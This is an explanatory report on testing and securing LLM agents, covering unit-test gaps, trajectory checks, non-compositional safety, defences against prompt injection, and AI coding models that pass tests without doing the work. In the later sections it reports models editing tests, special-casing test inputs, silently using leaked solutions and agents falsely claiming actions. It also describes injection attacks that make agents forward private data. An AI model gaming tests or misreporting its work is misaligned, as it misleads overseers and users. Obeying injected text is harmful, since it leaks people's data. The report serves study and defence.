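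HarnessTester then searched the latest versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers have confirmed 69 of the new bugs. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose developers had closed their repository to new reports. The model cost about $82 in total, though people still had to inspect every failing test.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets when it saves its history to a file. The code checked text, dictionaries and lists, but skipped any list inside another list. HarnessTester placed the secret "token-123" in such a list, as part of a valid tool call, and found it unchanged in the saved file. Finding the bug didn't require a real model, because the code leaks the secret every time it is in a nested list. Unit tests are very good at finding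 faults like this, provided a test includes the right kind of input.

### What agent developers leave untested

In a larger survey, Hasan and colleagues examined tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70 percent of the testing effort went to tools, workflows and other parts that behave predictably. Less than 5 percent went to the part where the model plans what to do, and only about 1 percent of test functions involved prompts. Developers mostly adapted familiar methods, such as checking that an answer contains an expected item, and rarely used newer testing tools made for variable outputs.

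The 1 percent figure may understate how much developers test prompts. A parser needs many small tests, while one prompt test may run a hundred conversations, and some teams evaluate their prompts outside the repository. But a prompt is often the only place where a shop's refund policy appears. If no automated test covers it, a developer can change one sentence of the policy and release the agent with every test passing.

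Developers also seldom test how an agent behaves under attack or when a service fails. According to Huo and colleagues, *Tangent*, a 2026 study of open-source agent projects, found that only 7 to 8 percent of tests concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those are about security. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and Shin (2026) examined 157 projects and found that developers concentrate on checking basic functions and restricting high-risk actions. They conclude that these practices only partly protect against such actions, because the restrictions don't consistently cover every route by which a model's output can take effect.

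### The case for judging whole trajectories

Some of these gaps would close if developers wrote more and better unit tests. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that others would remain. They reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and describe five mismatches between the assumptions behind simple module tests and the way agents behave. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

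| Mismatch | What the test assumes | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same input gives the same result | The same complaint leads to a payment in one run and a question in the next |
| Decomposition | Tests of modules and a limited set of interactions support claims about the system | Every tool works, but the agent pays before it looks up the order |
| Specification | Somebody can state the correct output | The policy says to escalate "when appropriate" |
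| Environment | Fixed doubles represent the surroundings | The payment service times out after it has already paid, and the agent tries again |
| Temporal | A system that was correct at release stays correct | A model update changes the agent's decisions a month later |

None of these five mismatches is unique to language models. Ariane 5 had an environment mismatch, and Uber's car had a decomposition mismatch. An agent differs in that it can easily have all five at once. Mirto and colleagues say that module tests remain necessary, but that the evidence for trusting an agent has to come from trajectories in realistic conditions. Research on this is uneven in quantity. Of the 262 papers they cover, 105 deal mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time.

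Failures in multi-agent systems support the argument about decomposition. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 trajectories from seven frameworks. They read 150 of these closely to develop MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises MAST's three categories. System design issues include agents that violate their assigned roles or lack a rule for when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment includes agents that ignore each other's input or restart a conversation. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the results.

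*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these categories made up 42, 37 and 21 percent of the failures in an earlier version of the study, which was based on just over 200 trajectories. The second category is the hardest for module tests to detect, because one agent can ignore another only when both are present. Coverage can also fail to reveal missing checks, because a test suite can execute every line of a program even when a necessary line is missing.

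Cemri and colleagues also argue that better models won't remove all of these failures, since even an organisation of capable people can fail badly if it is poorly structured. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this passage to support a design based on redundancy. The argument is plausible, but the trajectories come from models that are now well behind the best, so the percentages may have changed a lot. The labels in the full collection also came from a language model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws a more durable lesson from the categories, which is to put checks in the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding that the joint task is finished.

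A trajectory lets testers write rules that don't depend on the agent's exact words. For the refund agent, they could require that it look up an order before paying, never pay the same order twice, and announce a refund only after a successful payment. The last rule would catch the false "I have refunded your $40". The check has to use the harness's record of tool calls, since the model's account of its actions may be false.

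Recording trajectories also helps engineers find the cause of a problem they already know about. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Research, which sends several agents to search for information in parallel. Users complained that it missed easy-to-find facts, and the team could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or broken tools. After adding tracing to the live system, the team could locate the failures and fix their causes.

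### Towards a theory of agent testability

Huo and colleagues call for a theory that extends controllability and observability, including Freedman's version of them, to agents. They don't supply one, but the examples so far suggest what it would have to explain.

Observability is difficult because of the amount of data. An agent has the same hidden inputs as a single model call, and its own earlier actions keep changing them. A tester could in principle record them all, but Huo and colleagues note that a long trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. A useful theory would identify which parts of the trajectory a tester needs.

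Controllability is harder to achieve. Suppose a tester wants to examine the refund agent when a customer has changed the order number twice and the payment service has just timed out. The real model could take many runs to reach that point. The tester can reach it immediately by scripting the earlier steps, as Kohl and colleagues do, but the real model then continues from a history it didn't produce and might never have produced.

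For operator control, Huo and colleagues' checklist for organisations includes automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls, human review of high-stakes decisions and a procedure for undoing an agent's actions.

### The price of a whole run

Every end-to-end run of an agent costs money. The experiments in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) included 2,000 coding-agent runs, which cost about $1,600 in total, or 80 cents each. A single run is cheap, but one is rarely enough because results vary randomly between runs.

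By the $3/T$ rule, a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than 1 percent of the time in a given scenario. At 80 cents a run, this costs $240 per scenario, or $48,000 for 200 scenarios. The team would have to pay that again after every change to a prompt, a tool or the model. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent would cost ten times as much.

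Smaller test suites can easily miss a decline. If an update lowers an agent's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, a single test run will still pass four times out of five. A tester needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

These calculations also assume a perfect oracle. For written answers, many teams use another language model as the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5 percent of good runs and wrongly passes 5 percent of bad ones. If the agent really fails 1 percent of the time, the judge will report

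$$0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95 = 0.059$$

or about 6 percent, and most of the failures it reports will be false alarms. If engineers then halve the true failure rate, the reported rate drops only to about 5.5 percent. More runs make the reported figure more precise without removing the judge's errors from it.

Checking the final state of the world is often better than judging the text. Huo and colleagues cite τ-bench and OSWorld as benchmarks that do this. For the refund agent, the test would check the payment records to see who received how much. This is a reliable oracle for the payment, but it won't detect that the agent also sent the customer's address to the wrong person unless the test also checks outgoing messages.

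It can also be hard to tell why a whole run failed. In a run of 50 to 200 steps, a bad decision at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50. Huo and colleagues report that even leading models had low accuracy in identifying the responsible step on a benchmark built for this purpose. Unit tests help because an engineer who knows that the payment tool handles its inputs correctly can look for the fault elsewhere.

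Testers also have no accepted way to tell when they have tried enough trajectories. One tool call gives `run_turn` full line coverage, so Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of tool sequences, memory states and handoffs instead. But an agent that chooses among ten tools at each of 40 steps has $10^{40}$ possible sequences, and some tools are harmless separately but do damage in combination.

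## Safe modules that become unsafe in combination

An AI office assistant might have one module that reads the company's private files and another that sends messages to outside addresses. Neither can leak the files alone, because the first can't contact outsiders and the second can't read the files. An assistant with both can email the payroll to a stranger, even though neither module has a bug that a better unit test would find. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes almost the same pair, a file reader and a web client that each pass their own security checks.

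### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of case. It starts with a set $V$ of capabilities, such as reading files, and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of rules. Each rule $(S, T)$ means that a system with all the capabilities in $S$ also gets those in $T$. Together, $V$ and $\mathcal{F}$ form a capability hypergraph. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, an arrow in a hypergraph can start from several capabilities, and it applies only if the system has all of them.

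The closure of a starting set $A$, written $\text{cl}(A)$, is everything that the system can end up able to do. To compute it, start with $C_0 = A$, add the results of every rule whose requirements are met, and repeat until nothing new appears:

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup \{T : (S,T) \in \mathcal{F},\ S \subseteq C_i\}$$

The designer also lists a set $F$ of forbidden capabilities. A set $A$ is safe if its closure contains none of them.

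The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. Let $r$ be reading private files, $s$ sending messages outside, and $l$ leaking a private file. The only rule is $(\{r, s\}, \{l\})$, and $l$ is forbidden. Then

$$\text{cl}(\{r\}) = \{r\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{s\}) = \{s\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{r,s\}) = \{r,s,l\}$$

The first two closures don't contain $l$ and the third does, which completes the proof. Safe modules can't become unsafe in combination if every rule has only one requirement. In that case, every capability of the combined system traces back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and the module with that starting capability could have reached the same result alone.

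Every part of a safe system is safe on its own, because removing capabilities never makes a rule apply that didn't apply before.

Checking all the pairs of modules isn't enough either, even if every rule joins only two capabilities. Suppose $a$ and $b$ together give $x$, $x$ and $c$ give $y$, and $y$ and $d$ give something forbidden. If four modules have $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ respectively, every pair and triple of them is safe, but all four together are unsafe. One participant in the 2012 discussion about building AI from tiny modules asked whether dangerous behaviour must always show up first in some smaller group, and in this model it doesn't have to.

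### Known rules and unknown ones

Spera grants that it is "not a new mathematical observation" that safe sets can become unsafe when combined. Logicians knew of the same structure in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) then proved that the framework is equivalent to a small, well-understood fragment of logic that database researchers already use. Spera claims that the application to AI agents and several further theorems are new.

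Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a footnote says that a provisional patent protects the paper's methods. That doesn't affect the three-line proof, but it is a reason to check the theorems that build on it, and two of those theorems don't hold.

In the three-capability example, starting from nothing, $r$ alone adds one capability and $s$ alone adds one, but the two together add three. This contradicts the claim that capabilities have diminishing returns, and so removes the support for concluding that a designer who keeps adding whichever capability unlocks the most will do nearly as well as possible.

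A program can quickly check whether a set is minimally unsafe (unsafe, but safe if any one member is removed). It computes the closure of the whole set and then the closure without each member in turn, which takes 11 quick computations for a set of ten. The other theorem, that this problem is coNP-complete and so in practice hopelessly slow for large cases, could therefore be true only if P equals NP. Listing *all* the minimally unsafe sets, which isn't necessary for checking one particular system, can take impractically long. If a forbidden outcome needs 30 ingredients and either of two tools can supply each one, there are more than a billion such sets.

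A laptop can compute a closure almost instantly, even for a large system. The program keeps a count of each rule's missing requirements, lowers the count whenever one is met, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five requirements each, this takes on the order of 51,000 steps. So if engineers know every rule, they can combine all the modules' capabilities and compute what the composed system can do.

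Knowing the rules is the hard part. Suppose the office assistant has a calendar module instead of an email module, and its designer never thought of calendars as a way to send messages. The agent can invite an outsider to a meeting and paste the payroll into the description. The designer's list would omit this possibility, so someone who correctly computed the closure from it would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

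Spera also found that 383 of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks (42.6 percent) had a step that needed several capabilities together. This measures how often capabilities are combined, whether or not the result is harmful. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires a harmless combination of the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. An automatic rule did much of the labelling, people checked a sample of about a tenth, and results from two more benchmarks were still pending.

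*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring risk. It studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 had none of ten dangerous combinations of capabilities on their own. When these 651 were paired with each other, a scanner found a dangerous combination in 22.25 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs.

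Most of those hits were false alarms. The scanner searches for telltale words and code, so a phrase like "no API keys needed" can register as access to passwords. A person audited 200 of the hits and found that about 18 percent were real risks, after weighting for how common each combination was. That projects to roughly 4 percent of all pairs. A user who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs, and on average nearly two of them would be risky.

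The 4 percent figure is rough. A single auditor saw two language models' verdicts before deciding, and the projection assumes that a pair's hits are either all real or all false. The study also covers only pairs and only the ten listed combinations, so it would miss both the calendar trick and the four-module chain.

### Two machines that keep secrets until they are connected

In an older result from computer security, McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that two systems that each leak nothing can leak secrets once they are connected. Both systems handle secrets from the start, so neither supplies an ingredient that the other lacked.

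Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, work through an example in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996). They count a system as secure if nothing a public user sees rules out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

Machine A receives and sends any number of secret signals. At some point it sends the public message "stop", then publicly reports whether the number of secret signals before "stop" was odd or even. This report doesn't reveal whether A received any secret signals, because the count includes signals that A sent without being prompted. If the report is "odd", A may have received one signal and sent none, or received none and sent one. Machine B does the same, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

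Now connect them so that each machine's secret signals go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Every signal between them is in both counts. Suppose there are three:

| Secret signals from outside | A's count | B's count | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | Odd, odd |
| One, sent to A | 4 | 3 | Even, odd |

If the announcements differ, a public user knows that somebody outside sent a secret signal. Before the machines were connected, each machine's own signals hid the ones from outside. Now the other machine counts those signals too, so they cancel out when the two announcements are compared. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can find ways to combine several small leaks into a large one.

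McCullough's remedy is a stricter property called restrictiveness. Divide a machine's internal state into a secret part and a public part. The machine is restrictive if it meets these conditions:

- It accepts any input at any time.
- Secret inputs never change the public part of its state.
- If two states have the same public part, the same public inputs leave their public parts equal.
- Two such states can also produce the same public outputs, perhaps with different secret ones mixed in, and their public parts are still equal afterwards.

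B fails because a secret signal that arrives just before "stop" changes what B is about to announce.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, shows that restrictive systems stay restrictive when connected. If two copies of a connected pair, A and B, differ only in their secrets, A can send B the same public message in both. B may receive different secret signals in the two copies, but those can't affect the public part of its state, so its public behaviour can match as well. The same argument applies to each later message, including those from B to A.

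Engineers can prove restrictiveness for each module separately and conclude that the whole system has it too, provided that they define what is secret in the same way for every module and that the modules interact only through the channels included in the formal model. But it is very hard to see how a language model could satisfy restrictiveness. If the payroll and a customer's question are in the same prompt, any word of the payroll might affect the answer, while restrictiveness requires that the payroll have no effect on what the customer can see.

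### Which properties survive connection

"Never pay more than $100" is a rule about single runs, so anyone can check whether a run broke it by looking at one recording. If the shop's payment module satisfies the rule for every possible input, it will still do so wherever engineers connect it, because other modules can only send it inputs that were already covered. If it satisfies the rule only for some inputs, engineers must also show that the connected modules send only those inputs, as in the assume-guarantee reasoning about the taxiing aircraft.

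Whether a system keeps a secret depends on the whole set of runs it could produce, not on any single run, as McLean points out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994). The secret is safe only if certain other runs were also possible, such as one in which nobody sent the secret signal. Connecting modules rules out some combinations of runs, and if those include the ones that kept an observer from inferring the secret, modules that were each secure alone may leak it together.

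McLean gives an extreme example. A system that might do anything leaks nothing, because its public output is compatible with every secret input. It might, for instance, repeat each secret input as its next public output. A system that does only that leaks everything, even though its runs are a subset of the first system's.

An ordinary unit test checks one output at a time, but no single output can show that a module does not leak secrets. A tester has to run the module with different secrets and compare what a public user would see. As A and B show, a module that passes this test can still leak secrets when combined with another module.

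Feedback loops make it harder to combine safe modules safely. Noninterference roughly means that secret inputs don't affect what public users see. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that systems with this property keep it when they are connected without feedback, and gave a special method of connecting them that preserves it when there is feedback. Most agents have feedback, because tool results go back to the model.

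McLean suggests separability as a simpler alternative to restrictiveness. Separability requires every possible public history to be compatible with every possible secret one, and it still holds when modules that have it are connected in chains or loops. But it also prevents public events from influencing secret ones, so an assistant could not use a public web page to help write a confidential report.

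A module can also keep its safety property when it is combined with others, and the system can still be unsafe. After engineers connect the message module to the file reader, the message module still sends only the text it is given, but this doesn't guarantee that the payroll stays private. Leveson has this situation in mind when she says that safety belongs to the whole system. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same view to agents, and attributes their risks less to single tool calls than to how tools, data and contexts combine.

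### Rules for adding up safety scores

One response is to specify how safety evidence should change when modules are joined. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) stores each result as a "formal safety assertion", which records the property, a description, the measure, the score, the evidence and the test conditions. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested, so a score can't carry over to a new version unnoticed. A "composition calculus" defines how to update a score when a file changes, how to combine the scores of modules that work side by side, and which claims depend on which others.

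Zhao's case study is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its 8,000 documents have a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 0.80. The calculus takes the weighted average:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10000} = 0.92$$

This is correct as a description of the documents, but if half of the customers' questions are about the new ones, the accuracy of the material behind the answers is about 0.875. The number of documents doesn't show how often customers ask about each one, which is the old problem of the operational profile.

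Zhao's rule for voting models can overstate the robustness of a majority vote. If one model scores 0.8 for robustness and another 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, and calls this conservative but doesn't prove that it is. For example, three models might each answer eight of the same ten questions correctly. If the first and second both fail question 1, the first and third question 2, and the second and third question 3, the majority is wrong on three questions. The vote then scores 0.7, while the rule gives 0.8. Knight and Leveson found the same dependence between failures in their 27 programs.

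In the calculus, the claim that the chatbot is truthful can also depend on accurate data and good retrieval. Both are necessary, but a chatbot can retrieve the right document and still misstate it.

In the last part of the case study, a monitor checks a sample of the deployed chatbot's answers. The error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, probably because customers have started asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. This exceeds the policy's 4 percent limit for an automatic rollback, so the previous version goes back into service. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is sensible. It detects the problem by measuring the whole system in real use, not by combining the scores of separate modules. The document score is still 0.92.

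Module scores are still useful for finding the cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that engineers can't diagnose a multi-stage retrieval system from a single score, and that they need at least as many independent measures as the system has stages. The 5 percent figure is enough to justify a rollback, but engineers can't tell from it which module to fix.

### Keeping dangerous permissions apart

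Another reply is to stop the ingredients from meeting. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is aimed at prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as a line in an email, gets a model to follow it as an instruction. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these in one session:

- untrusted input
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

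A spam message could tell an email assistant to forward the whole inbox to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no access to private mail, or needs a person's approval before it writes to a stranger. The shop's refund agent combines untrusted input, private data and the ability to act, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money. It would therefore need supervision.

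Applying the rule requires knowing everything the session can reach, but it doesn't require understanding how the modules work inside. That is a great advantage when one of them is a language model. Meta also says that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes. An agent with private files, outgoing email and no untrusted input satisfies the rule, but it can still accidentally send the payroll to the wrong person.

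*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes the restriction more specific. A program outside the model records what the agent has done in the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file can no longer send external email. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attack had already manipulated the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100 percent to zero in all four areas tested. The agents' usefulness scores also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings.

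Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions produces a forbidden outcome, but only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the program admits actions one at a time. The first condition requires the same knowledge of the whole system that Spera's closure needs, and the calendar trick would get past both methods. The proof also assumes that an attacker can't work across sessions, so it doesn't cover an agent that copies a secret into a shared note today and emails the note tomorrow. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which enforces similar rules, found that the computer time was negligible and that the human effort of writing the rules, defining exceptions and checking the results mattered more.

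*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches permissions to the data, which avoids the need to list combinations. Suppose payroll data may go to the screen and the internal chat, while a public web page may go to those two and to external email. A summary of both gets only the permissions they share, so it can't go to external email, however many tools have handled it in between. Permissions can shrink along the way but never grow. Like restrictiveness, this rule is designed to still hold when modules are connected, and it comes closer than the others to working from facts about each module.

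The scheme still needs some knowledge of the whole system. Someone must correctly describe where each tool can send data, and a calendar module wrongly described as purely internal would defeat the scheme. The program that enforces the rule must also be able to see the data move, and Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to explicit flows of this kind. An agent might read a confidential merger plan and then email a supplier "Let's talk on Tuesday" if the deal is on, or "Let's talk on Wednesday" if it is off. The email contains no part of the plan, but the supplier may still learn from it whether the deal is on.

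## AI-written code that passes its unit tests

Language models also write much of the ordinary code that connects tools, checks permissions and moves data. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company's engineers accepted into their shared codebase in May 2026. The average engineer there shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Other programmers are also using AI more. Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a large host of source code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

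Anthropic's engineers still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge. Their control over the code therefore depends heavily on unit tests and code review, which programmers developed for code written by people.

If a programmer reads the refund policy, writes `decide` and passes three tests, the code probably handles the other cases correctly too, because following the policy is the easiest way for a person to pass. Passing is therefore some evidence that the programmer understood the policy. That evidence is much weaker when the author is working to pass the tests.

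### Three tests and a wrong function

The three tests of the refund module expect "pay" for a $40 claim after 10 days, "refuse" for a $40 claim after 45 days and "escalate" for a $250 claim after 10 days. This function passes all of them:

```
def decide(days, amount):
    if days == 45:
        return "refuse"
    if amount == 250:
        return "escalate"
    return "pay"
```

The code would pay a $900 claim on a year-old order. For order ages from 0 to 365 days and whole-dollar claims from $0 to $1,000, it gives the right answer in 4,163 of 366,366 cases, or about 1 percent.

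Line and branch coverage are both 100 percent, as they were for the correct version. The mutation score rises from 50 to 100 percent because the code fits the tests so closely. Changing 45 or 250 by one now makes a test fail, so the tests catch all four of the equivalent faults.

A person would be unlikely to write this by accident, but training can favour it. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt (often by running tests), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grade depended only on the three tests, the function above would earn as much reward as a correct one.

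Models also reason about how their work will be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though their prompts didn't mention one. Anthropic thinks most of these cases didn't involve gaming the grader. But they show that the model often treated the grader as part of the task.

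### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models game tests on tasks that nobody can pass honestly. It changed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects, to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The prompt told models to put the instructions first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had ignored the instructions.

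GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9 percent of the equivalent puzzles. It also passed 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in a second version, where two tests require different results from the same input. GPT-5 might have taken the wrong value in the first version for a late correction to the instructions, but that wouldn't explain its passes in the second.

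Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the exact test input, as the refund function above does. Some returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or counted the calls to a function so that it could give a different answer the second time. The Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

Small changes to the set-up made a large difference on the tasks with conflicting tests:

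| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to hand over a task is easy to provide and hardly reduced success on the original benchmark, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Relying on prompts is risky, since wording that nearly eliminated the problem on puzzles did little on realistic code (first two rows).

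Newer models do better, though not on everything. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45 percent of another set of impossible coding problems, or 37.5 percent when prompted not to. Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5 percent, or 20 percent when prompted not to.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counted training episodes in which the model looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials. On a large group of coding tasks, the model did this and earned a reward in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. All the models tried this far more often, in 20 to 28 percent of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 tried it least. At a rate of 0.06 percent, training would still reward cheating in about 600 of every million episodes.

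These counts also depend on the judge, which was another Claude model. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for gaming in their transcripts, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. If Anthropic's judge similarly misses gaming on long, realistic tasks, the true rate is higher than reported.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the solution was somewhere in the project's files, for example in a newer copy of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. The code might be good, but the user would wrongly conclude that the model had solved the problem. Endor Labs, a security company, found a similar problem with Fable 5, confirming that the model cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, nearly always by recalling published fixes from its training data.

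### Accepted patches that were wrong

Code can also pass its tests and still be wrong when the agent has not gamed them. Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that a person has already fixed. The agent writes its own patch (a set of changes to the code), and the benchmark counts it as correct if it passes the tests that came with the person's patch.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The test covered only data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two had different lengths. It passed the test but crashed when only x had a missing value.

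The same code has a worse failure that produces no error. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, the first x is missing and the last y is missing:

| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | missing |

Both columns have four values left, so the length check passes. But the patch pairs 2 with 2, 3 with 4, 4 with 6 and 5 with 8, and the fitted line is y = 2x − 2. A correct function drops rows 1 and 5 and fits y = 2x.

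To find such patches, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests, for about $1.60 per task, and ran them on both the human patch and the agent's. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, 28.4 percent of the accepted patches were wrong in SWE-bench Lite and 15.7 percent in SWE-bench Verified, two versions of the benchmark.

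They also found that the program that reads the test results sometimes mistook a line of commentary for the name of a test, so the benchmark ignored the real test. Together, the two problems had let 345 wrong patches through, and correcting them affected 24.4 percent of the entries on the Verified leaderboard. OpenAI had hired 93 professional developers to check the tasks, but they were looking mainly for vague instructions and tests that reject good code, so they could miss tests too thin to catch wrong code.

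OpenAI later stopped using SWE-bench Verified, partly because models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, and others have tests that require details missing from the instructions. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found tests that require a particular class name the instructions never give.

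The pass rate of the best models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task reaches only 70 percent, so the top score must include at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

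### What maintainers would merge

A project needs more from a patch than correct behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

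The adjustment uses 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR counts 68 percent acceptance as a score of 100, and a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which unit tests don't check. Others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the code, and the tests missed these errors in behaviour.

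Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after review, so METR doesn't conclude that models are unable to write acceptable patches. METR expects better prompting to remove many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, is meant to grade some of what maintainers look for. Digital Applied (2026) describes it as combining hidden tests, a list of quality criteria and checks for known bad patterns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on the benchmark's main set of 53.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 53.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 50.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI had instructed Astra to produce "clean, mergeable code", so the comparison may favour it slightly. These scores are lower than those on SWE-Bench Pro, but the tasks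 also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much difficulty the quality criteria add. Models scoring at this level still produce code that needs a lot of review.

### Reading eight times as much code

METR's 68 percent is also evidence that whether a patch is accepted depends partly on who reviews it and when. Human reviewers turned down almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, even though they rated the human-written patches as 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average.

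Reading time is the other limit. Suppose an engineer in 2024 wrote 100 lines a day and spent half an hour reviewing 100 lines by colleagues, at 200 lines an hour. With eight times as much code, reviewing colleagues' work takes four hours. The engineer also needs to read the 800 lines the model wrote for them, which takes another four. An engineer who still spends half an hour on review reads one line in sixteen.

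Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change before engineers can merge it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that it would have caught about a third of them. That is a gain, because all of those bugs had got past whatever checks existed at the time. But about two thirds would still have reached users, and an analysis of past incidents can't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

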